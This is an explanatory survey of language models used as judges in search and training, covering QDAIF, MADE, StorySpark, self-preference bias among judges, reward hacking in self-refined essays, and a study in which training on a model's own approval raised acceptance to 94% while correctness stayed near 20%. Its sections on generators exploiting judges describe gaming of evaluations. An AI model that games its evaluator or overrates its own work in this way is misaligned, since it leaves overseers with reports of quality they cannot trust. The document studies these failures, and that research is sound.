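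The system scores quality by prompting the second model with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text is a good story on the requested topic. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "yes" rather than "no". Two stories that would both get a "yes" can therefore score 0.96 and 0.99, so the search can still keep the higher-scoring one. The model's probabilities for "romance" and "horror" determine the genre in the same way. These probabilities change unevenly as a text changes, so the researchers made the bins narrower towards the two ends.

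### What readers made of the texts

The researchers ran QDAIF for 2,000 steps on stories and on opinion pieces about eating vegetables, and repeated each run five times. They measured success by adding up the best quality score from every cell. QDAIF had a higher total than the simpler methods in the main comparison, but the scores came from the same model that had guided the search.

Human readers provided a separate check. Six annotators, drawn from the paper's co-authors and their colleagues, read texts without knowing which method had produced them. They rated each text from 1 to 5 and assigned it to a category, such as romance, horror or neither. Two people read each text, which gave 280 annotations across the whole study. The main results are averages over three sets of texts:

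| Method | Human quality-diversity score | Mean human rating | Human–AI agreement on category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt, no search | 0.767 | 4.13 | 0.800 |
| Same examples in shuffled order | 0.696 | 3.50 | 0.700 |
| Random search | 0.606 | 3.30 | 0.733 |
| Search on quality alone | 0.650 | 3.53 | 0.633 |
| QDAIF | 0.772 | 3.90 | 0.833 |

The human quality-diversity score adds up the readers' ratings for each category they recognised, so a method that produces excellent horror but no romance scores poorly.

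Each row is based on only 15 texts. With two readers per text, agreement of 0.833 and 0.633 corresponds to 25 and 19 matching labels out of 30, a gap that could be due to chance. QDAIF's lead over the fixed prompt, which showed the model the three hand-written examples every time, is negligible, and readers rated the fixed prompt's texts higher. The study therefore gives little evidence that 2,000 steps of selection improved on the fixed prompt.

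The study gives better evidence that a model can sort texts by kind. Overall, the model agreed with a reader about the category 73% of the time, as often as two readers agreed with each other. When both readers chose the same non-neutral category, the model agreed with them 95% of the time.

### High scores that readers did not share

The model's quality scores and the readers' ratings generally rose together, but they were uncorrelated among texts that the model scored between 0.995 and 1. The researchers suspect that the search had found phrasings that raised the model's score without improving the text. Another possibility is that the difference between 0.996 and 0.999 doesn't reflect quality even in texts that weren't selected to exploit the model. Either way, differences in this range strongly affect the search, because once a cell holds a text that scores 0.996, the search replaces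 it only with one that scores higher.

A clearer sign of exploitation appeared when the researchers removed the hand-written examples and let the model write the first texts from a bare request. The model's total scores were comparable with those in the original set-up, but the human quality-diversity score fell from 0.772 to 0.383 and the mean rating fell from 3.90 to 2.23. The researchers again suspect that the search drifted towards unusual texts that the model rated highly but readers did not. The examples seem to have kept the stories readable, which selecting for the model's score alone did not do.

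The score could also miss an improvement. When the researchers replaced the generator with one about five times as large, the readers' mean rating for the stories rose from 3.43 to 4.03, but the model's total score fell.

An appendix compares the judge with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. The embedding model scored a text's quality by its similarity to the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The easiest way to score well is to write something close to that phrase, and the highest-scoring texts did so. In all four pairs of otherwise identical searches, readers preferred the texts from the search that used the judge, with ratings of 3.2 against 1.7 in the standard set-up. Each rating comes from only five texts, but the exploit is clear from the texts themselves. Repetition is evidently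 less effective at raising the score from a judge that answers a question about a text than at raising a similarity score.

In a further experiment, GPT-4 both rewrote poems and rated them from 1 to 10, on a grid of five genres and five tones. By GPT-4's own ratings, the search reached a total of 130, compared with 76 for the same number of poems written without guidance. However, directly asking GPT-4 for a good poem of a randomly chosen genre and tone scored about as high as the best version of the search.

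*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* suggests using several different models as judges, in the hope that their blind spots would not coincide.

### MADE splits a request into requirements

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, tried to make the judge more consistent. A language model asked more than once whether a chart is good may give different answers. Their method, MADE, has a model split the request into requirements that a judge can check one by one, such as whether the chart is a scatter plot and whether it has a title.

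A "creator" model then writes several candidates, and the system runs any code to produce the finished chart or program. The judge marks each requirement as met or not met and writes comments on what is wrong. A candidate's score is

fitness = (requirements met) / (total requirements).

The best candidates pass unchanged into the next generation, and the top half become parents. The creator revises the parents by following the judge's comments, and the cycle repeats until a candidate meets every requirement or the rounds run out.

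The experiments used four candidates and three rounds, with the small model gpt-4.1-nano as the creator and the stronger gpt-4o as the judge. Such a search produces at most 16 candidates, so it would be unlikely to find a one-in-a-thousand exploit by luck. But the creator also receives the judge's comments, which indicate what the judge would score highly, so exploits do not have to arise by luck. On a chart-drawing benchmark, the comments raised the average score to 59.85, from 54.30 with numerical scores alone.

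### Who scored MADE's results

Zhao and colleagues report large gains on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Comparison | MADE | Final scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevAI | Building AI software | 39.9% of requirements met | 61.9% | Not named |
| InfoBench, hard set | Following instructions with many constraints | 72% of responses perfect | 95% | Not named |
| BigGen | Reasoning, planning and other abilities | 4.28 out of 5 | 4.90 | MADE's judge |
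| MatPlotBench | Drawing charts | 46.20 out of 100 | 59.85 | MADE's judge, comparing with a reference image |

The gains on BigGen and MatPlotBench therefore depend on scores from the judge that guided the search. The MatPlotBench result is somewhat stronger evidence because the judge had a correct chart for comparison. The near-perfect average on BigGen shows that the search found answers its judge scored highly, but doesn't show that anyone else would rate them so highly.

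Zhao and colleagues do not say who scored the other two benchmarks, and they report no human ratings. Model judges often favour longer answers, but length does not explain the InfoBench gain, since the evolved responses on the hard set averaged 1,987 characters, compared with 2,025 for the originals.

The DevAI result is hard to interpret without a named scorer. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, built this benchmark from 55 development tasks with 365 requirements, and had several kinds of evaluator score the same three software agents. The figures that Zhao and colleagues give for the three agents are identical to those from one of these evaluators, an AI agent that opens the relevant files and looks for evidence. For GPT-Pilot, the strongest of the three, the scores varied enormously:

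| Evaluator of GPT-Pilot's programs | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Plain language-model judge | 4.1% |
| Three human experts, after discussion | 29.0% |
| AI agent that inspects the files | 39.9% |

All three evaluators scored the same programs. The AI agent matched the experts' verdict on 84% of GPT-Pilot's requirements, but it was too lenient on balance. MADE's true figure could be well below 61.9% if a similarly lenient judge scored it, and the comparison with 39.9% may not be valid if some other judge did.

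Evolution also accounts for only part of the 22-point difference. The best of MADE's first four candidates already met 48.5% of requirements, and the three rounds of evolution added 13.4 points. Over those rounds, the number of tasks with every requirement met fell from two to one, which is too small a change to show a decline. But the search met many more requirements without completing any more tasks, and the fitness function gives no extra credit for completing a task.

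Zhao and colleagues also tested the judge's consistency by adding noise to the chart images and, separately, making the judge's replies more random. Repeated scores for the same chart stayed close together, especially for high-scoring charts. A search needs this consistency, but a chart that reliably misled the judge would also get consistently high scores.

### The limits of a checklist

Judging requirements separately can prevent one strong impression from influencing every score. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) first had a judge score texts on 11 measures at once. The scores tended to rise and fall together, which made it hard to pick out well-written but derivative texts, so the study switched to a separate call for each measure. MADE's judge scores the whole list of requirements in one call, so it may still have this problem.

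A judge's verdict can also depend too little on the requirement itself. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 health conversations by reversing the meaning of the criterion and leaving the response unchanged. A judge that applied the criterion should have reversed its verdict every time, but it did so for only 16.8% of responses from Gemma and 32.2% of those from LLaMA. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but the researchers checked them by hand and faults are unlikely to explain rates this low. If a verdict depends mainly on the judge's general impression of a response, splitting the request only repeats that impression several times.

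The list can also be wrong. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) gives an example in which unnecessary criteria cause an incorrect response to outscore a correct one. Suppose a request has one essential requirement and a model adds two trivial ones. Under MADE's formula, a correct answer that meets only the essential requirement scores 1/3, and a wrong answer that meets only the trivial ones scores 2/3. A generated checklist can omit necessary requirements, as GenProg's tests did, but it can also add ones that nobody wanted.

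### Evidence for goals that no code can score

Zhao and colleagues describe their aim as a move from "computable metrics" to "describable qualities". This is a good reason to try such a search, because much of what people want from a story, a chart or a piece of software is easy to describe but impossible to calculate. An imperfect judge may still steer the search in a useful direction, but its own scores cannot show whether it has. Testing that would require blind human ratings of enough candidates to detect the claimed difference, and a comparison with methods that use the same budget without the search.

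Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *StorySpark*, evolve story premises one part at a time, from the background and the characters to the final twist. DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes the parts and scores each partial premise for fascination, completeness and originality. When selecting among alternatives for a part, the system favours those that no rival matches or beats on all three scores, rather than those with the highest average. An original but incomplete idea can therefore survive until later parts complete it.

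The model that guided the search gave the finished premises an average score of 86.2 out of 100, compared with 85.0 for the best alternative, a direct prompt with a few examples. GPT-5.2, which played no part in the search, rescored the premises and found almost the same lead overall and a larger one for originality, at 6.6 points compared with the first model's 4.4. The gain is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of the model that guided the search, although both models may favor the same kind of story.

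Four people also rated 20 premises from each of four methods on a five-point scale:

| Source of premises | Fascination | Completeness | Originality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StorySpark | 2.70 | 4.08 | 3.12 | 3.30 |
| MoPS, which combines ready-made parts | 2.90 | 4.04 | 2.66 | 3.20 |
| Reddit writing prompts | 2.81 | 2.04 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| Storium, a storytelling game | 2.15 | 2.54 | 1.88 | 2.19 |

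People agreed with the models about originality but found the evolved premises slightly less fascinating than those from MoPS, while DeepSeek had rated them slightly more fascinating. The human study left out the direct prompt with examples, which was the closest competitor.

With twenty premises, the originality gain is fairly credible, but the overall lead could easily be luck. Suppose the average ratings of different premises have a standard deviation of half a point. A study would then need about 20 premises per method for an 80% chance of detecting the 0.46-point difference in originality, about 100 for the 0.2-point difference in fascination, and about 400 for the 0.1-point difference overall.

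Human ratings of software take longer. The three experts who scored the DevAI programs spent 86.5 hours on three systems, including discussions. A similar check of MADE would take about 29 hours, which is a long time to spend on every candidate in a search but reasonable for the final results.

### Judges that change during the search

A search has time to find a fixed judge's weaknesses, and the judge may stop distinguishing between candidates once most of them meet its criteria. Several systems from 2026 therefore revise the judge as the candidates improve. This makes scores from different stages hard to compare, because a candidate accepted under lenient criteria could keep a high score it no longer deserves. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) evolves agents together with their evaluators, but changes the scoring rule only between fixed periods, so all candidates within a period are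 scored by the same rule.

*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) describes a system that revises individual criteria. Each new criterion has to apply to the task, respond to actual failures and separate good candidates from bad ones. It then goes through a probation period before becoming active. The system deactivates a criterion that stops being informative, but can reactivate it if the failure it detects reappears. This matters in a long search because an old exploit may come back once nothing penalises it.

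*SkillCoach* (2026) accepts a revised set of criteria only if it does better than the current set on held-out examples, and an increase in the judge's confidence is not enough. This rule helps prevent arbitrary changes, but the held-out examples are not a hidden check because they decide which criteria survive.

Training the judge and the generator together carries a greater risk. *EvoRubrics* (2026) warns that its approach may amplify biases the two share, especially when both start from the same model. In *EvoLM* (2026), where one model learns to write both the responses and the criteria, the share of criteria that checked correctness fell from 26% to about 10% in one version of the experiment. The percentages alone don't show whether more concrete checks replaced these criteria or the criteria as a whole drifted away from what matters.

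Some systems keep part of the evaluation fixed to limit such drift. *EvoRubric* (2026), a separate system despite its name, adds new criteria but never changes its original ones or the model that applies them. *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (2026) also keeps the judge model fixed and changes only its criteria. *ARCO* (2026) trains an evaluator alongside an agent, but pushes the evaluator's scores for individual steps to add up to the observed result of the whole task. The evaluator can then shift credit between steps but can't inflate the total much.

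Another option is to improve the judge and freeze it before the search begins. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) does this with a judge's written criteria, so the same run always gets the same verdict. If the judge's reply is missing or unreadable, the run fails.

Of these systems, *JET* has the clearest hidden check. It evolved a judge on clothing purchases in a simulated online shop, froze it, and used it to guide 40 rounds of search for programs that shop for other goods. The true rewards for the other goods were hidden until the search ended, and the developers also tested the winning programs on new tasks. When the search started from a simple program, the winners earned an average reward of 0.79 on the new tasks, compared with 0.70 when the judge used a fixed, hand-designed rubric and 0.63 when the model that wrote the programs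 also chose the best ones. Rewards were about as high on the new tasks as on the search tasks, so the programs had not merely adapted to particular tasks.

Much of what the judge had learned was ordinary code. With its language model switched off, it predicted rewards for clothing purchases slightly more accurately, with an average error of 0.115 instead of 0.117. The language model still helped by writing comments that guided the next revisions. This approach requires related tasks with known rewards, such as buying an item that can be checked against the order. Fiction has no such rewards, so a judge of stories would have to learn from human ratings.

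## Essays revised and graded by the same model

Code can't grade essays reliably, so checking a language model's grades requires human graders. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) compared human grades with a model's grades for college essays that the same model had revised. Over five revisions, GPT-3.5's grades rose well above the human grades, and GPT-4's rose above them by a smaller margin. Both models are now several generations old. The experiment did not settle whether it mattered that the same model wrote and graded the essays, and researchers have since studied that question in much newer models.

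### Five revisions of 23 essays

The experiment started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of the model, the judge, graded each essay from 1 to 10 on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style. It also gave an overall grade and wrote comments. A second copy, the author, used the grades and comments to rewrite the essay. Both copies had the same rubric. Each new draft replaced the old one whatever its grade, so the judge could influence the essay only through its feedback.

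The researchers let the judge and the author each see either one or three previous rounds of the exchange, which made four settings. Revising every essay in every setting gave 92 sequences of drafts per model.

Three people graded each draft using the same rubric, and nobody graded two drafts from the same sequence. Another copy of the judge also graded each draft separately, without seeing any of the earlier exchange. The author never received this copy's grades.

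With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human graders gave similar grades to the original essays. The judge's grades then rose and levelled off, while the human grades fell in the last round. A copy of the model that saw each draft alone gave grades that stayed close to the human ones. The human graders agreed with the judge in the loop that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but their grades on the other three criteria levelled off after one revision or fell in the later ones.

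Pan and colleagues published a sample sequence of revisions to an essay about a student who led a school speaking team. The original essay opens with a wind so loud that the student can barely hear passing cars. The judge gave it 5 for details and asked for vivid sensory descriptions. In the rewrite, the wind drowns out the passing cars, and the judge praised the "vivid sensory descriptions" and raised the grade to 8. The author then changed some words in the opening paragraph and added two sentences at the end about the lessons of the experience, and the grade for depth rose from 7 to 9. When the author returned the same text unchanged, the judge lowered its grade for details from 9 to 7, so some of the movement in the grades was evidently noise.

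The gap between the judge's scores and the human graders' was clear when the model saw the same number of earlier rounds as reviser and as judge, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues conclude that sharing a context matters more than its length. The evidence is suggestive, but each setting had only 23 sequences, and finding a significant gap in one setting but not in another does not show that the two settings differ.

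GPT-4's grades were also too high, but by less. Human grades lagged behind in the middle rounds and rose again in the later ones.

### The shared-misreading hypothesis

Pan and colleagues suggest that the judge and the author rely on the same shortcuts because they are the same model, so an edit that looks like an improvement to the author also looks like one to the judge. They also suggest that the problem gets worse as the two roles' shared history grows, because the opening instructions that distinguish them become a smaller part of each one's input.

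The results support only part of this explanation. The copy that graded each draft alone was also GPT-3.5 and used the same rubric, so it should have overrated the drafts too if GPT-3.5 always misread the rubric in the same way. The exchange between judge and author must therefore have caused the misreading or made it much worse.

The experiment also does not show that using one model for both roles was the problem, because Pan and colleagues never paired different models. A judge from another company might have raised its grades just as much after seeing the author follow its advice. But that simpler explanation does not explain why the gap would shrink when the two roles saw different amounts of history. Testing whether sharing a model matters would require a different model to judge the same essays with the same visible history.

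### Justified and unjustified self-preference

Other researchers have studied whether judges favour their own work in single comparisons, without a revision loop. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines self-preference as rating one's own outputs above other texts that human annotators consider equally good. The equal-quality condition is needed because a strong model that usually picks its own answers may be right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers to separate justified self-preference from the harmful kind, in which a model chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one. Stronger models showed more self-preference, but much of it was justified because their answers were better.

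Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, express the total bias as

bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − j),

where a is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better, u is how often it picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and j is how often it does so when that answer is better. Suppose a judge's answers deserve to win 60% of the time. It picks them in 95% of those cases, and in 40% of the cases where they deserve to lose. Its bias is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.13, so it awards itself 73% of the wins instead of 60%.

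But the 40% may not reflect any preference by the judge for its own work. The judge got those questions wrong, so it may be unable to tell which answer is right. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong answer from another model. If the judge picks that answer 36% of the time, only 4 of the original 40 percentage points are due to self-preference.

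They applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, using 16 models and nine datasets. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. Some strong effects remained. On multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answers 19.3 points more often than other models' wrong answers.

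The control also reversed a finding about model size. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' verdicts with the combined verdicts of three strong models and concluded that larger judges favour themselves less. The smallest Qwen2.5 model overstated its own win rate by 41.7 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points for a model 28 times as large. Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed data from that study and found that the smallest model picked the worse answer 49.8% of the time, about what chance would give, whether that answer was its own or another model's. The larger model picked its own worse answers 9.2 points more often than other models' worse answers.

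This correction matters a lot for explaining a judge's errors but less for a search, because any bad candidate the judge accepts does harm, regardless of why it was accepted. In the example above, removing all self-preference would only reduce the share of wrong answers the judge accepts from 40% to 36%.

### Recognition, familiarity and disguise

A judge may show self-preference because it recognises its own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Koki Wataoka and colleagues offer another explanation, that judges favour text they find predictable. A model's own writing is usually predictable to it, so it could favour that writing without recognising it.

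On either account, disguising the text might help. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with questions about long passages. When the judge's own answer was wrong, recognising an answer correlated with preferring it at 0.63. They then had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Human raters saw no difference in quality. Among four additional judges, this raised accuracy on questions they had answered wrongly by 3 to 7 points, but three of the four still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

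Mahbub and Feng tried a more thorough disguise by having the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. The judge then recognized its own answer more often, and its harmful self-preference increased. With the difference in style gone, the judge apparently chose the answer it agreed with. Rewording an answer can't remove that kind of preference unless it also changes what the answer claims.

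Restyling worked better on open-ended questions, where there is often no single correct answer. When Chen and colleagues had a third model rewrite both answers in an "attractive" style, Llama-3.1-8B's excess win rate when judging its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story ideas from a fixed list of 200, then graded one another's choices on a seven-point scale. The models' choices were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify the source of a set 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average grades. But after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly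 everything the same grades, the average difference was 0.003 points. This is evidence against familiarity as an explanation for self-preference, at least when the choices involve no writing.

Labels had a much larger effect. Describing a set as "your own selection" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its grade by 0.43 points on average, whether or not the label was true. Chae and colleagues found a smaller effect on overall grades for research proposals, although the same label lowered feasibility grades. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) also found that models rate their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models.

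These results suggest that a shared history might inflate grades by making a draft look like the judge's own work. In the essay experiment, however, nobody told the judge that the author was a language model, let alone the same one.

### Checklists and objective criteria

Dividing a grade into yes-or-no requirements, as MADE did for charts and software, does not remove self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether answers met requirements that code could check, such as containing no commas or passing a particular software test. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it passed its own failures by the rate at which it passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

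On simple writing instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. On software tests, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio looks worse than it is, because GPT-5 judged 97% of all the tests correctly. A judge that wrongly passes 0.5% of other models' failures and 10% of its own would also have a ratio of 20.

GPT-5's failures might have been harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 models had judged them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. However, this grouping controls for how hard a program is for judges in general, not for mistakes peculiar to GPT-5. If GPT-5 misunderstands a problem when it writes the code, it may well misunderstand it in the same way when it judges the code. This is Pan and colleagues' hypothesis, applied to a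 setting where the correct verdict is known, and it does not require GPT-5 to favour its own code.

On medical conversations, where many of the criteria are subjective, GPT-5 scored itself more than 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five judges did. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored itself almost 11 points higher than the panel did.

### Self-preference in current models

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers from 1 (best) to 8 without being told which model wrote each one. The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer. Both ranks are for the same answer, so the comparison controls for answer quality.

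| Model | Average rank from itself | Average rank from the others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

The study reports the differences, and the average ranks are calculated from them and from how often each model ranked itself above a competitor. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5 could not rank itself much higher than the others did, because they already ranked it near the top. Without the rubric, the average was almost the same, at 1.26 places.

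Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the average by 0.09 places. This seems to conflict with the effect of labels on story ideas. One possible reason is that a model may not connect a product name with itself, whereas the label "your own" is unambiguous.

Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review, so the differences show that each model disagrees with the others about its own work, but not that the others are right. GPT-5.6 Sol may detect something good in its answers that the other seven miss, but the same would have to be true of all eight models to explain the whole pattern.

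*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested slightly older models and did not find the same uniformity. Judges chose between pairs of answers that two strong models had graded as nearly equal. Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed little bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently picked its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43% for answers from other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Self-preference is common in recent models, but its size and direction depend on the model and the measure.

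### What separating contexts or models can fix

When one model writes and judges every candidate in a search, its preference for its own writing does little damage by itself, because raising every grade equally leaves the ranking unchanged. This preference matters when the search compares the work of several models, compares a rewrite with a human original, or stops once a grade reaches a fixed level. Errors shared by the writer and the judge do more harm because they raise some candidates above others.

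The essay experiment compared human originals with a model's rewrites. The copy of GPT-3.5 that saw each draft alone did not noticeably overrate the rewrites, so a simple tendency to grade its own writing higher cannot explain the inflated grades.

Giving the judge a fresh context is therefore a sensible and easy first step. It should see the rubric and the current draft, but not its earlier comments or any indication that the draft is its own. This should reduce score inflation caused by the history or labels. But the separate copy never influenced the drafts, so, like the judges in EvilGenie, it might be less accurate if its scores guided the revisions.

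Changing how the judge reaches its verdict has had mixed results. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers on five criteria separately and take a majority vote, which reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that long reasoning before the verdict reduces harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues, using their stricter control, found that reasoning reduced self-preference in some cases but increased it in Qwen models.

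Using a different model as the judge removes the generator's preference for its own work and any mistakes that only the generator makes. Mahbub and Feng recommend this for comparisons between models. The judge should preferably come from another developer, because Ansari and colleagues found a bias of 1.27 places when they counted both models from the same family. However, that average includes each model's judgments of its own work, so it does not show how large the bias is towards the other model in the family.

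Using a panel of judges can also help. When Pombal and colleagues combined the votes of five models from different families, self-preference fell and accuracy stayed the same or improved, but some bias remained. The quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families, so a weaker judge from another company may be a poor replacement for a strong one, because it will fail to spot more of the bad candidates. Even a strong outside judge can miss errors that models from different families share, and candidates optimised for one model's approval can sometimes win another's.

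## Answers optimised for a model's approval and audited against hidden solutions

Maths problems, unlike essays, usually have a correct answer, so a researcher can train a model to win a judge's approval, keep the correct answers hidden throughout training, and then use them to count how many approved answers are wrong. Zhou (2026) did this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%.

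### Training on a model's own verdicts

The problems came from GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic word problems. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, both generated the candidates and judged them. The judge received the question and the candidate's working and final answer, but no reference answer. It scored each candidate from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as acceptance. It was instructed to grade strictly, solve the problem independently and ignore any instructions inside the candidate.

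In each iteration, the generator wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. When the judge accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, the two became a training pair. The training method, direct preference optimisation, then made the accepted answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. Each run had two iterations, and Zhou repeated the main experiment with three random seeds.

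The hidden check used 1,319 other questions from the same collection. For each one, a program compared the model's final answer with the published solution, which neither the generator nor the judge had access to. The solutions are whole numbers, so there was little doubt about which answers were correct.

As a control, Zhou rewarded the generator for exact matches with the correct answers instead of for the judge's approval. This raised accuracy by 3 percentage points without the same inflation, so the inflation came from the judge's verdicts and not from the training method. The small gain also helps to explain why accuracy stayed flat under the judge, since even a perfect evaluator improved the model little in such a short run. The problem with the judge was that its verdicts indicated a large improvement when there was none.

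### The judge–truth gap and its ceiling

The judge–truth gap is the share of candidates that the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Let *a* be the generator's accuracy, *t* the judge's true-positive rate (the share of correct answers it accepts) and *f* its false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts). Then

acceptance = a × t + (1 − a) × f.

Before training, the figures were a = 0.209, t = 0.964 and f = 0.651. The formula gives 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716, which matches the observed 72%. The judge was already unreliable. It accepted nearly all the correct answers, but also so many wrong ones that only 28% of the accepted answers were correct.

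Subtracting *a* from both sides gives

gap = (1 − a) × f − a × (1 − t).

The last term represents correct answers that the judge rejects, which can only make the gap smaller. Since *f* cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. After training, the gap was about 0.74 and its ceiling about 0.80. The judge must therefore have accepted at least about 92% of the wrong answers, and more if it rejected any correct ones.

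No judge can approve more than 100% of answers, so the gap between its approval rate and the generator's true accuracy cannot exceed the generator's error rate. A generator that is right 95% of the time can produce a gap of at most 5 points, while one that is usually wrong can produce a very large one. This fits the finding in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) that models learned to exploit their judges only on hard prompts.

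Zhou repeated the experiment with four sizes of Qwen3 on a sample of 128 test questions. The last column is 100% minus the accuracy after training:

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Acceptance after | Gap (points) | Ceiling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 18.0% | 15.9% | 79.4% | 63.5 | 84.1 |
| 4 billion | 30.5% | 29.9% | 90.9% | 60.9 | 70.1 |
| 8 billion | 32.0% | 33.1% | 95.1% | 62.0 | 66.9 |
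| 14 billion | 42.2% | 39.1% | 92.2% | 53.1 | 60.9 |

The larger models were more accurate and so had lower ceilings, but they came closer to those ceilings than the smallest model did to its own. Within this range of sizes, using a larger model to judge its own answers did not protect against exploitation.

### Selecting from 16 programs

Best-of-N selection produced a similar gap without any training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench and then judged them. Zhou ran every program on unit tests that the judge never saw. As the number of candidates per problem grew from 1 to 16, the gap for the selected program rose from 0.20 to 0.588, but the share of selected programs that passed the unit tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

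Because the judge is flawed, drawing more candidates makes it more likely to accept at least one, even on problems the generator cannot solve. Selection can raise the success rate only on problems where the generator writes both correct and wrong programs and the judge can tell them apart.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that judges are much worse at comparing answers to the same prompt than their overall record suggests. Across 5,000 chatbot prompts with four responses each, one judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt, where the judge gave tied scores in 67% of comparisons. Selecting by its scores captured 21% of the improvement possible with perfect selection. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly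 raised this share from 21% to 61%.

### Earlier over-optimisation curves

Longer selection can also lower true quality, as it did in Wahi's five-output example. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect with trained reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used these to select answers, and then scored the selected answers with the large model. This "gold" score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising.

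For best-of-n selection, the gold score closely followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers away from what the generator normally writes. The constant α describes the initial gain in quality and β the rate at which over-optimisation reduces it, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β). The distance grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.35 for 16 candidates to 2.43 for 1,000 and 3.16 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000.

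Where the decline begins depends partly on how much data the reward model was trained on, and more data gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted value of d². Once K exceeds about log M, searching harder brings no further gain without more comparisons.

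Zhou's curve differs in that true success was nearly flat. One reason is that the judge gave only a yes or no verdict, with ties among accepted programs broken at random. Once the judge has accepted a few programs for a problem, further candidates cannot score any higher. A reward model always ranks one answer above another, so a longer search keeps moving towards answers that the model overrates.

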